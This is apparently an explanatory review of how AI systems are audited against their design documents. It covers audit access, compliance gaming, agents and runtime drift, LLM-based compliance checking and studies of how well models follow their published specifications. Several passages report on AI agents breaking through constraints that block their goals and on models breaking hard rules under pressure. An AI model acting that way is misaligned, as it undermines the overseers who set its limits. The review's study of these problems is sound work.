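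Claims about rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the sepsis developer claims that the language model reading doctors' notes invents an infection in fewer than 1 note in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no invented infections in n notes would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 notes with no invented infections to support the claim with 95% confidence. If one turns up, the auditor needs about 4,700 notes in total, with no others. The developer tested the model on 2,000 notes, and even a perfect result would support only a claim of about 1.5 in 1,000.

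These figures hold only if the auditor samples at random from the kind of patients and notes the software will process. Three thousand notes by the same ten doctors provide much less evidence than three thousand drawn at random.

### What testing from the outside misses

Random sampling also gives almost no protection against failures that depend on an unusual input. If a model misbehaves only when a note contains one particular phrase, a sample of 3,000 ordinary notes may never include it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss such problems. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

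Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings. An auditor with the weights can calculate, instead of guessing, which small changes to an input would push the output furthest in the wrong direction. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities the developer had suppressed. Internal access can occasionally support a claim that something does not happen. For example, if a developer claims that its chatbot does not flatter users by agreeing with their politics, finding no trace in the model's internal state of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence than thousands of conversations without flattery. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques are imperfect and that nobody yet understands the largest models in detail.

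They also want "outside-the-box" access to records such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. These records help an auditor decide where to look, so an honest design document, such as one that discloses a lack of rural data, is useful even where it proves nothing. The developer's staff can help too. After METR, an independent evaluator, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach.

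Later the same year, Cen and Alur put more trust in testing from the outside. They argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because the results show what the system does, while other evidence is less conclusive. Such tests reveal few trade secrets, and auditors can repeat them after the developer changes the technique. They agree that these tests cannot show what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice, but they think full access is often unnecessary.

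The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and much of the difference depends on which claims the auditor is checking. For a claim about sensitivity, a large independent sample of patients is better evidence than any inspection of the weights. For a claim that the software has no hidden function, access to the code and the model matters much more. Even good access currently has limits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable models. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer.

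### Claims that need a judgement

Comparing the sepsis software with its design document cannot settle whether the software should raise three false alarms for every true one. Kroll and colleagues write that even a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification does not make the specification lawful, sufficiently detailed or good policy.

Regulators can turn part of a judgement into a test an auditor can apply. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, urged the EU to do this by translating the vague concepts in the draft AI Act into verifiable criteria. In the sepsis case, a regulator could replace "fair to all ages" with a rule that sensitivity may not differ by more than five percentage points between age groups. The system would fail that rule, because the developer reports sensitivity of 0.86 for patients over 80 and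 0.94 for everyone else. Choosing the five-point limit still takes judgement, but a regulator can choose it once, in public, instead of leaving it to each developer.

Kroll and colleagues want people to keep the power to review fairness after decisions have been made, because lawmakers often write ambiguous rules on purpose and computer scientists have several competing definitions of discrimination. A fixed criterion is easier to audit, but a later review can consider harms that nobody anticipated. A regulator can use both, as long as passing the audit doesn't protect the developer from the later review.

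### How paper compliance arises

The accounting scholar Michael Power, who wrote *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), has long been sceptical of what audits achieve. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes his description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit changes some of its work to produce things an auditor can inspect, such as signed forms, logs and registers. The audit becomes a ritual if the auditor inspects only those things and everyone is reassured by the result. This is a general argument about organisations and does not show how often AI audits go wrong. It applies least to a test on new patients, because filling in forms does not help the software catch more cases, and much more to an audit of a company's procedures.

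The simplest way for a developer to comply only on paper is to write claims too vague to fail. The regulator could respond by specifying the measures, the groups and the minimum values, but developers will then work towards the measures. Kroll and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the regulator asks only for sensitivity, the sepsis company can raise it by sending more alerts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set some of the criteria themselves.

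A developer can also make precise claims about only a carefully chosen part of the product. The sepsis company might submit its decision trees for audit but leave out the language model that reads the notes, even though that model's errors change the scores. Casper and colleagues similarly complain that early outside audits of OpenAI's GPT-4 concentrated on dangerous capabilities and apparently did not cover matters such as misinformation and discrimination. A regulator needs the power to widen an audit's scope and enough technical knowledge to notice what is missing. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

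A developer can also produce a match by changing the document after testing. If it promises a sensitivity of 0.90, measures 0.86 and then lowers the promise to 0.85, the document will match the product. Dated versions make this change visible. The developer could lodge a commitment to the document with the regulator before testing, and the regulator could later compare the original with the final version. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to sign records of a model's data, code and settings and tie them to the exact file that users download. Ordinary model cards have no signatures, version control or integrity checks, according to *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format. Even with dated versions, a developer could run private tests before making any promise, or lodge several versions and later produce only the most flattering one. To prevent the latter, the regulator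 has to require a single version and keep count of how many each developer lodges.

Drift and updates can also make an accurate document outdated. Kroll and colleagues note that when a system learns continuously, a description of its rules is obsolete as soon as the developer discloses it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails. For the sepsis software, the finding on sensitivity might lapse when the company releases a new version, when a hospital changes its record system, or when the software starts rejecting more than 5% of records. Run-time checks such as Malta's harness can detect the last of these. Somebody has to compare the alerts with later diagnoses to detect a fall in sensitivity.

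An auditor's own interests can undermine the audit. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who choose and pay their auditors can shop around for a lenient one, and that auditors may compete by being less rigorous. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A regulator could assign auditors from a list and pay them out of a fee charged to all developers. That would remove the incentive to please a particular client but would not give auditors more skill or time.

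Even an independent auditor may check only that the required documents exist, for example by confirming that there is a signed and dated test report without repeating any of the test. The false reassurance can do harm, as it can with box-ticking in industrial safety, and Casper and colleagues warn that it also reduces scrutiny from elsewhere. The remedy is partly to require auditors to repeat a sample of the tests and partly to penalize false statements. Kroll and colleagues suggest that if a company cannot or will not open one of its commitments, the authorities should assume the worst about the contents, much as American courts can when somebody destroys evidence.

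A regulator that can adopt only a few of these remedies should probably start with liability and required measures, and add an auditor whom the developer didn't choose. Liability alone rewards vague promises, as in Malta and Illinois. Requiring measures makes promises more specific, but developers who face no liability still have an incentive to give optimistic figures.

### When the developer's yardstick is wrong

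Most of these remedies help make the document true, but a true document can still contain a bad definition. Suppose the sepsis company counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor recorded the diagnosis. In a test, doctors recorded 400 cases and the software flagged 368 of them, a sensitivity of 0.92. Specialists then read every patient's notes and found another 100 cases that nobody had recorded. The software had flagged 20 of these, which the company's definition counts as false alarms. Under a better definition that includes the unrecorded cases, the software caught 388 of 500, a sensitivity of 0.78.

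This mistake could easily happen, since a model trained on recorded diagnoses learns to recognise the patients whom doctors already recognise. The company would meet a required minimum of 0.90 by its own definition. Dated versions would show only that it had used the same definition all along. Nothing has changed, so nothing would trigger a new audit, and the run-time checks would find nothing unusual about the inputs. The company would not be liable for a false statement about its results, because it has made none. An independent auditor told to compare the product with the document would also pass the product.

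The regulator can still define sepsis itself and require every developer to use that definition. If it suspects a problem, it can also widen the audit to include a review of unrecorded cases. An auditor who is free to choose the criteria could do the same without waiting for the regulator. But auditors can choose badly too, and a developer could fail a test that it had no way of expecting. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a formal opportunity to correct factual errors before publication, but a dispute about the right definition of sepsis is not a factual error that either side can correct.

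### Agents and frequent updates

Now suppose the company adds an agent, software that uses a language model to pursue a goal through a series of actions. When an alert arrives, the agent searches the patient's notes, books a blood test and messages a doctor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study of British and EU regulation, explains that the user of an agent sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, and may bring in other tools and agents. The design document can list the agent's permissions, and an auditor can check them, but the document can't list every sequence of actions the agent might take.

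An agent's failure rate depends on whether the auditor counts actions or tasks. If an agent breaks a limit in 1 out of 1,000 actions, and each action carries the same independent risk, it will break a limit at least once in about 18% of 200-action tasks. In practice the risks are not independent, since an early mistake can cause later ones, so an auditor has to test whole tasks, which take longer and vary far more than single actions.

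Reed and colleagues also describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. This can happen without a new release or a change to the model, so a rule that requires a new audit after each release would not apply. They consider supervision after the event ineffective against this risk, which strengthens Ellul and colleagues' case for run-time limits. However, Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may break through a constraint that blocks its goal.

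Frequent updates also leave too little time to collect evidence about each version. The hospital in the developer's test had 480 sepsis cases in a year, or about nine a week, so an auditor there would need about 27 weeks to collect 253 new cases. If the company updated the model every week, it would have replaced the audited version 27 times by then. Using several hospitals would shorten the wait, and using stored records would avoid it, though the records lose value with repeated use.

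The auditor of such a product may have to check the update procedure instead, for example by confirming that the company tests every new version on fresh records and withholds any that fails. The methods of Kroll and colleagues and of Liu and Sharma are well suited to this. However, the audit then checks what the company does before each release, not how many patients the software catches. The company can follow the procedure and still release software that catches fewer patients than claimed, particularly if its release test is too small.

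Agents also tend to combine parts from several companies. According to Reed and colleagues, the hospital may never hear of weaknesses that the underlying model's developer knows about, and the developer doesn't know how others will use the model. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so an auditor who found that each company's part matched its document would still not have tested the combination that the nurses use.

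## Experiments on writing, reading and checking the documents

An audit is limited by what the people doing it notice. Developers forget things when they write design documents, and auditors skim, misread and run out of time. Researchers have tested parts of the writing and checking in controlled studies, a few with human volunteers and most with language models as writers or checkers.

### Writing the document

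Templates such as datasheets and model cards are supposed to make developers think about problems they would otherwise miss. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked whether aids like these help engineers find and address ethical concerns while they prepare training data. Boyd gave an answer for datasheets in the title of a 2021 paper, *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. But an engineer who notices that a dataset contains no rural patients can still release the model, or leave the gap out of the design document.

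Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested DocML, a tool that prompts developers to complete a model card. It works inside computational notebooks, where data scientists mix code, results and notes. DocML shows the model card's headings beside the code, explains what belongs under each, warns about empty sections and links sections to the code they describe.

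Bhat and colleagues randomly assigned sixteen people to work with or without DocML, eight in each group. All had shared at least one machine-learning model before. Each participant received a notebook and a poor model card. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and improving the card, then about 20 more building a new model and updating the card to match.

Three of the eight people in the DocML group wrote something about ethics, for instance that the model used race and ethnicity, and nobody in the other group did. This evidence is encouraging but weak. If three of the sixteen people were going to mention ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from opening the tool until the end of the second task.

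The study's second result matters more for audits. Bhat and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants that the model card was wrong in three places: the software library, the training settings and the description of the data. Each group had eight people, so each had 24 chances to correct a mistake. The group without DocML corrected 10 and the group with DocML corrected 9. The only person in the DocML group who corrected two mistakes was the one whose tool wasn't working.

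DocML's links between text and code resemble Malta's traceability register, and participants liked them. Those without the links spent a lot of effort looking for the right code, and one scrolled through the whole notebook several times. But finding the code more easily did not lead people to correct more mistakes, and about 60% of the mistakes remained in both groups. An auditor whose only job is to look for mismatches would probably do better than these participants, who had a model to build and were new to the tool, but developers often update documents in conditions much like these.

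DocML did help keep copies consistent. It stores the model card inside the notebook, so there is one text to maintain. In the group without it, six of the eight people corrected the model card but left the notebook's own notes unchanged, so the two no longer matched. This supports building every version of a design document from one master copy.

Lucaj and colleagues refined their TechOps templates with feedback from system developers, platform engineers, legal experts, managers and product specialists at several companies. They wanted to know whether people could use the templates and fit them into their work. Usability matters, but people can still fill in an easy-to-use template with false statements.

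### Judging compliance from the document alone

For most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, someone at the developer will read the technical documentation and decide whether the system complies with the AI Act. Companies and researchers are interested in having language models do some of this reading. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with legal experts.

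Almost no real technical documentation is public, so Marino and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write some in three steps. It first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and monitoring exams. Next, it received one of five articles of the Act and described subtle ways the system could violate that article. Finally, it wrote the part of the documentation that covered the article. The researchers steered a third of the resulting 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

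One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts hazards on city roads. Its developer trained it mainly on data from wealthy central districts. Poorer and suburban areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system scored incidents there as 17% less risky on average. The excerpt discloses all of this, describes an incomplete correction and states that the operating manual warns users.

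Six people with legal training, ranging from a law student to qualified attorneys, rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt. SafeRoute received 2, 3 and 3. The experts' agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the variation came from one consistently severe expert and one consistently generous one. In the worst case, an excerpt about risk management received 1, 5 and 5.

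The models read the same excerpts and the relevant article. The table compares four of them with the middle of the three expert scores.

| Model | Same score as experts | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Using the median helps the models somewhat, because it reduces the effect of individual experts' quirks. But in a separate test on 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a good enough substitute for each of three individual experts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

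The direction of an assessor's errors matters as much as their number, because scores that are too low waste a developer's time, while scores that are too high let a faulty system through. o3 mini scored too high more than half the time. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh removed most of its tendency to score too high, but its scores then matched the experts' less well overall, and it was no better at telling good systems from bad ones.

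A more basic limit of AIReg-Bench as a test of auditing is that it measures only whether a reader recognises an admitted problem as a breach of the law. The instructions for inventing violations excluded lies and missing details in the documentation, so every fault was disclosed in the document, as SafeRoute's was. A developer who didn't know about the gap in its data, or chose not to mention it, would have produced an excerpt with fewer visible faults and probably received a higher score.

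### What fluent documents are worth

The experts also rated how plausible each excerpt was as real documentation from a large company, and 77% of their ratings were a 4 or 5. The systems were fictional, and Marino and colleagues had told GPT-4.1 mini to make up evidence and research findings where necessary. They had picked that model partly because it was cheap.

A detailed, well-organised document used to be some evidence that its developer had done the work, because inventing hundreds of consistent details took almost as much effort as measuring them. That is no longer true, so an auditor can learn from such a document only by checking its claims against something harder to invent, such as a signed test log, the training files or a new test of the software.

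Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favorable assessment from a language model. If a regulator used a publicly available model for its first review, a developer could privately submit drafts to the same model and revise them until one passed. The revisions might improve the system, but improving the wording would take much less work. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping secret which model it uses and what instructions it gives, and by using the model only to pick out claims that a person should check.

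### Comparing the document with the code

Scientific papers are good for studying how well a description matches a program, because computing researchers often publish a paper describing a method together with the code meant to carry it out. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 635 discrepancies between papers and code and tested whether 22 language models could find them.

Ninety-two of the discrepancies were real and came from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce other people's results. In one, the paper gives a formula that rescales data using two learned quantities, but the code first maps both quantities to the range 0 to 1. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering working code so that it no longer matched the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted only meaningful differences in method, so they excluded ordinary bugs and different default settings.

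The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies (43 of 92). GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial ones, but it had an advantage because it had created them. Stronger models than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest one tested, have appeared since, so these early 2026 rates are probably too low for the best models now.

A model can report a real discrepancy that isn't on the list. To count false alarms fairly, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the discrepancies that three models reported for 20 papers. They combined the real ones with those already known and got 129 discrepancies.

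| Model | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 63 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 76 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 57 | 31 |

When the two larger commercial models reported a discrepancy, they were usually right. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that anyone can download, found slightly more discrepancies but also raised far more false alarms. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed discrepancies the more serious problem, which is surely true for audits too. An auditor can check nine false alarms in a day or two, but has no way of knowing about the 63 discrepancies that GPT-5 missed. The true number missed is probably higher, because the 129 include only discrepancies that someone has found.

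There were more than six discrepancies per paper. Each of the 20 papers was included because somebody had already found a problem with it, so they are not a fair sample. Still, most of the researchers presumably meant to describe their code accurately. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest innocent causes, such as simplifying the text for readers, changing the code after writing the paper, or having one person write the paper and another the code, and companies do all of these things too.

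The models were best at noticing steps that the paper described but the code lacked, and worst at noticing important steps in the code that the paper never mentioned. A reader can check the code for each step the paper describes, but has to decide without the paper's help which of the many unmentioned details matter. Malta's traceability register has the same weakness, and this result suggests that using a language model for the comparison doesn't remove it.

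The models found fewer discrepancies when a paper and its code were longer. Half of the papers, together with their code, came to less than about 57,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The code of a commercial medical product may be many times longer, so an auditor would probably have to divide it up and could then miss mismatches that involve several parts.

Software engineers have long studied a smaller version of this problem, in which a comment no longer matches the function it describes. Early tools used hand-written rules, and recent ones use language models that can also correct the comment. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that these tools usually receive one function and one comment. An auditor with a design document must first find which of thousands of functions a sentence refers to.

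### Turning a rule into a test

Reading code reveals little about learned behaviour, so other researchers have compared documents with what models do. They have mostly used model specifications, in which developers state how their language models should behave. A specification resembles the part of a design document that covers purpose and limits, but it contains few numbers. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

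*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI, for example, tells its models to be "rationally optimistic". To test this rule, *SpecEval* uses a language model to generate situations in which it would apply, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The language model then writes messages the student might send. The model under test answers them, and another language model, given the rule and examples of good and bad answers, judges whether each answer complies. In one test, GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic promises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered encouragement without them.

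Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 messages for each rule, or 2,360 in total. Their main measure is how often a company's models follow that company's rules, as judged by the company's own model. This is a deliberately low standard. Anthropic's models were judged to comply 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Averaging the judgments of models from all three companies gave similar results.

These percentages don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues chose messages of varying difficulty to get both good and bad answers, and most real conversations are probably easier. The comparison between companies is also unreliable, because Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research project, and a company with easier rules will score better with the same model. In a later experiment, *BMMS* (2026), every model tested, whichever company had built it, scored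 higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec.

*BMMS* also tested GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on OpenAI's hard rules, which allow no exceptions. The model broke them in 31.7% of tests designed to put it under pressure, compared with 41.5% for the older GPT-4o. Two Claude models broke the same rules 22% and 23% of the time, so writing the rules did not make OpenAI's models better at following them than a competitor's. Auditors therefore have reason to test a published rule even when the developer clearly takes it seriously.

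Developers run such tests too. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that every developer with a specification should report how closely its models follow it and how the developer ensures this. Published scores would give auditors a specific claim to check, something most specifications don't provide.

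### How ambiguous rules show up

A model can fail a test because the rule is badly written. Most models in SpecEval scored poorly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, which tells a model to try to prevent harm, but also to say it lacks expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the judges marked the models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its intent. An auditor who only checked these models against the rule would have blamed them for a fault in the document.

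In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for bad rules on a much larger scale. They reasoned that models will fill the gaps in an unclear specification in different ways, so disagreement between models should point to the unclear rules.

The experiment began with a list of more than 3,000 values, such as diplomatic cooperation, and language models wrote requests that set two of these values against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. A model has to choose between following the instruction and protecting the business from a bad decision. Twelve models answered each request, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

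Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of those scores, which increases as the scores spread out. They calculated it for both values and used the higher figure. If five models score 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 on following the instruction, the standard deviation is about 0.5. If they score 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, it is about 2.4, well above the 1.5 threshold for high disagreement. Of roughly 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

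Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. Several of the researchers worked at or with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. All five models broke the specification in 0.7% of the cases where they largely agreed with each other, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. When five very different answers all break the specification, a likely explanation is that its rules conflict. For instance, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid helping with dangerous activities. A model asked a borderline question about a hazardous subject can therefore violate the safety rules by answering or the principle of good intentions by refusing.

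The three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also disagreed about whether answers complied. Across 5,000 answers, any two of them agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of the answers and o3 to 36%. In one case, a user asked for the details of a bank's system for judging loan applications, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer because it said that the model had no access to the real system, while o3 rejected it because it didn't warn that the model was not a financial adviser. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness.

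Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is an imperfect guide to flaws in a specification. Models may disagree about a perfectly clear rule because their developers trained them differently or because some are less capable. They may also agree where the specification contradicts itself, because they all resolve the contradiction in the same way. Xie and colleagues therefore searched the text of the Model Spec for contradictions, without looking at the models' behaviour.

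Xie and colleagues divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped those on related behaviour. A language model then looked for pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together. For each pair, it had to describe a specific situation in which both rules applied and show that nothing else in the document settled the conflict. It reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. One arises when a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains an error and to return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave alone anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs.

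Eight of the 13 reported contradictions were false alarms, but the search cost only about $11 for each of the five confirmed ones, which OpenAI's staff began discussing. Nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed. A regulator could run a similar search on a design document before any auditor starts work. It would detect conflicting entries, such as a promise to score every patient and a limit that rejects incomplete records, but it would not detect a wrong definition of sepsis that the document uses consistently.

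A regulator could also compare judges before accepting a document, by asking several people or several language models what test result would prove each claim false. If they disagree about whether the sepsis software's minimum sensitivity applies to each age group, the developer should rewrite the entry. Fixing the entry before the audit is much easier than arguing about its meaning afterward.

### The experiment that is still needed

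None of these experiments measures how well a complete audit works. Bhat and colleagues put mistakes in a model card but were studying people who write documents. Marino and colleagues invented faulty systems but didn't build them. SciCoQA includes deliberately altered code, but its models didn't run the code or test a finished product. SpecEval tests behaviour without examining code. A more direct test would be to plant known faults in a working AI system, give auditors its design document, its code and the running software, and count how many faults they find.

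To show whether the document helped, such an experiment would need a second group of auditors who receive the same system without it. The document might even do harm by drawing auditors' attention to the functions that the developer chose to describe. SciCoQA comes closest to making this comparison. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the leading models only the code, without the paper, the share of real discrepancies the models found fell by an average of 19 percentage points, or about half. But part of that drop is to be expected, because it is hard to recognise a mismatch with a paper without reading it. A regulator needs to know whether auditors with a document find more of the faults that hurt people, including faults that don't contradict the document.

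The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors find 60% of planted faults with the document and 40% without it. With one fault in each system, researchers would need about 97 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. Planting several faults in each system would reduce the number of audits needed, but not proportionally, because a careless auditor will tend to miss all of them. Paying professionals for nearly 200 audits would be expensive, so researchers could use language models as the auditors in most of them and pay people to repeat enough to see whether the results hold for human auditors.

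Which faults researchers add would matter more than how many. In the sepsis software, they could change the alert threshold so that it contradicts the document, add code that secretly copies patients' records, which the document doesn't mention, and count as sepsis only the cases that doctors recorded, a definition the document states openly. If auditors found the changed threshold every time and the other two faults almost never, averaging the three detection rates would make the audit look much more useful to patients than it is.

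## Field studies of published documents and of those who write and audit them

Most field studies use documents that developers have published, because researchers can rarely get the confidential files that regulators and auditors see. Researchers usually count how many topics each document covers. With a checklist, they can do this for thousands of documents without running any of the systems, but a document with invented figures under every heading would get the maximum score.

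### Model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of those without cards had few users.

The researchers' software searched each card for keywords that would reveal the usual sections.

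| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training sections are probably common because they are easy to write. About 40% of them list settings that a developer can copy from the code. More than four in five cards had no section on evaluation, and about as many had none on limitations, although a buyer or an auditor would need these sections most.

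Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a keyword search can miss results under an unusual heading. Most of the figures were averages over a whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

Among the most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production use. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer from blame, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the model will fail.

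Software tools for building models had automatically written 542 of the 639 environmental sections. This is probably an improvement, since the tools track emissions and few developers would have done so themselves. However, a filled-in section does not always show that somebody thought about the subject.

These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 newer Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation and the computing power it needs. Only about 60% mentioned uses the model was not suitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can make sense of the model's outputs. Documentation may well have improved since 2022, but 100 selected cards are a poor comparison for a count of every card on the site. In both studies, developers seem to describe how they built a model more readily than where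 it shouldn't be used.

### Public summaries of medical devices

The FDA reviews a long submission for each device it authorises and publishes a much shorter summary for many of them. Researchers scored 1,012 summaries of AI devices, authorised up to December 2024, on 17 characteristics of the model and its testing. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance measure, and nearly half reported no clinical study.

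After the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021, the average score was 0.88 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The increase is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small on a 17-point scale, and other things changed in those years too.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the published summaries for 691 devices and found similar gaps. The summaries gave a sample size for 46.7% of the devices, patient demographics for 4.5% and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. A hospital with many elderly patients could not learn from most of the summaries whether the developer had tested the device on anyone over 80.

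The FDA's reviewers may have seen results by age group in the full submission that were left out of the public summary. A low score is therefore evidence about what hospitals can find out, but little evidence about the quality of the review.

But some of the missing evidence probably doesn't exist. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. According to HealthDay, they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Only three studies measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries and on automated queries of a medical database, so it will have missed some trials. A tool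 that only sharpens an image may not need a trial. Still, a developer can verify that its software detects what it is documented to detect without anyone having checked whether patients do better as a result.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documents of 14 healthcare AI products, which earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. All 14 developers specified their product's inputs and outputs. Five disclosed where the training data came from, and three explained how people had labelled it. The products with no scientific publications scored lowest, which suggests that much of the useful information was in research papers rather than in the documents that came with the product.

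### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The companies that build the largest general-purpose models have far more money and staff than most people who upload to Hugging Face. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored these companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data, and their average score rose and then fell.

| Edition | Average score | How the researchers got their information |
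|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | They searched for public information themselves |
| 2024 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched for information on six others; many indicators were new or stricter |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the fall as a reversal of earlier progress, but part of the fall must come from the harder indicators. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, because companies used their reports to publish information they had not released before. The three averages are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

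There are better signs of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used in training, but disclosed neither in 2025, though its overall score was one of the highest. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. A stricter marking scheme might have discouraged some companies from submitting, but it can't explain why AI21 Labs withheld figures it had been willing to publish before.

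Scores within the 2025 edition are easier to compare. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and components.

The most serious gap for an auditor is in testing. Companies published many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. An auditor could therefore rerun a test and get the published result even if the model had only memorised the answers.

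### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 lets researchers study what happens when a law makes audits compulsory. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page explains that an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

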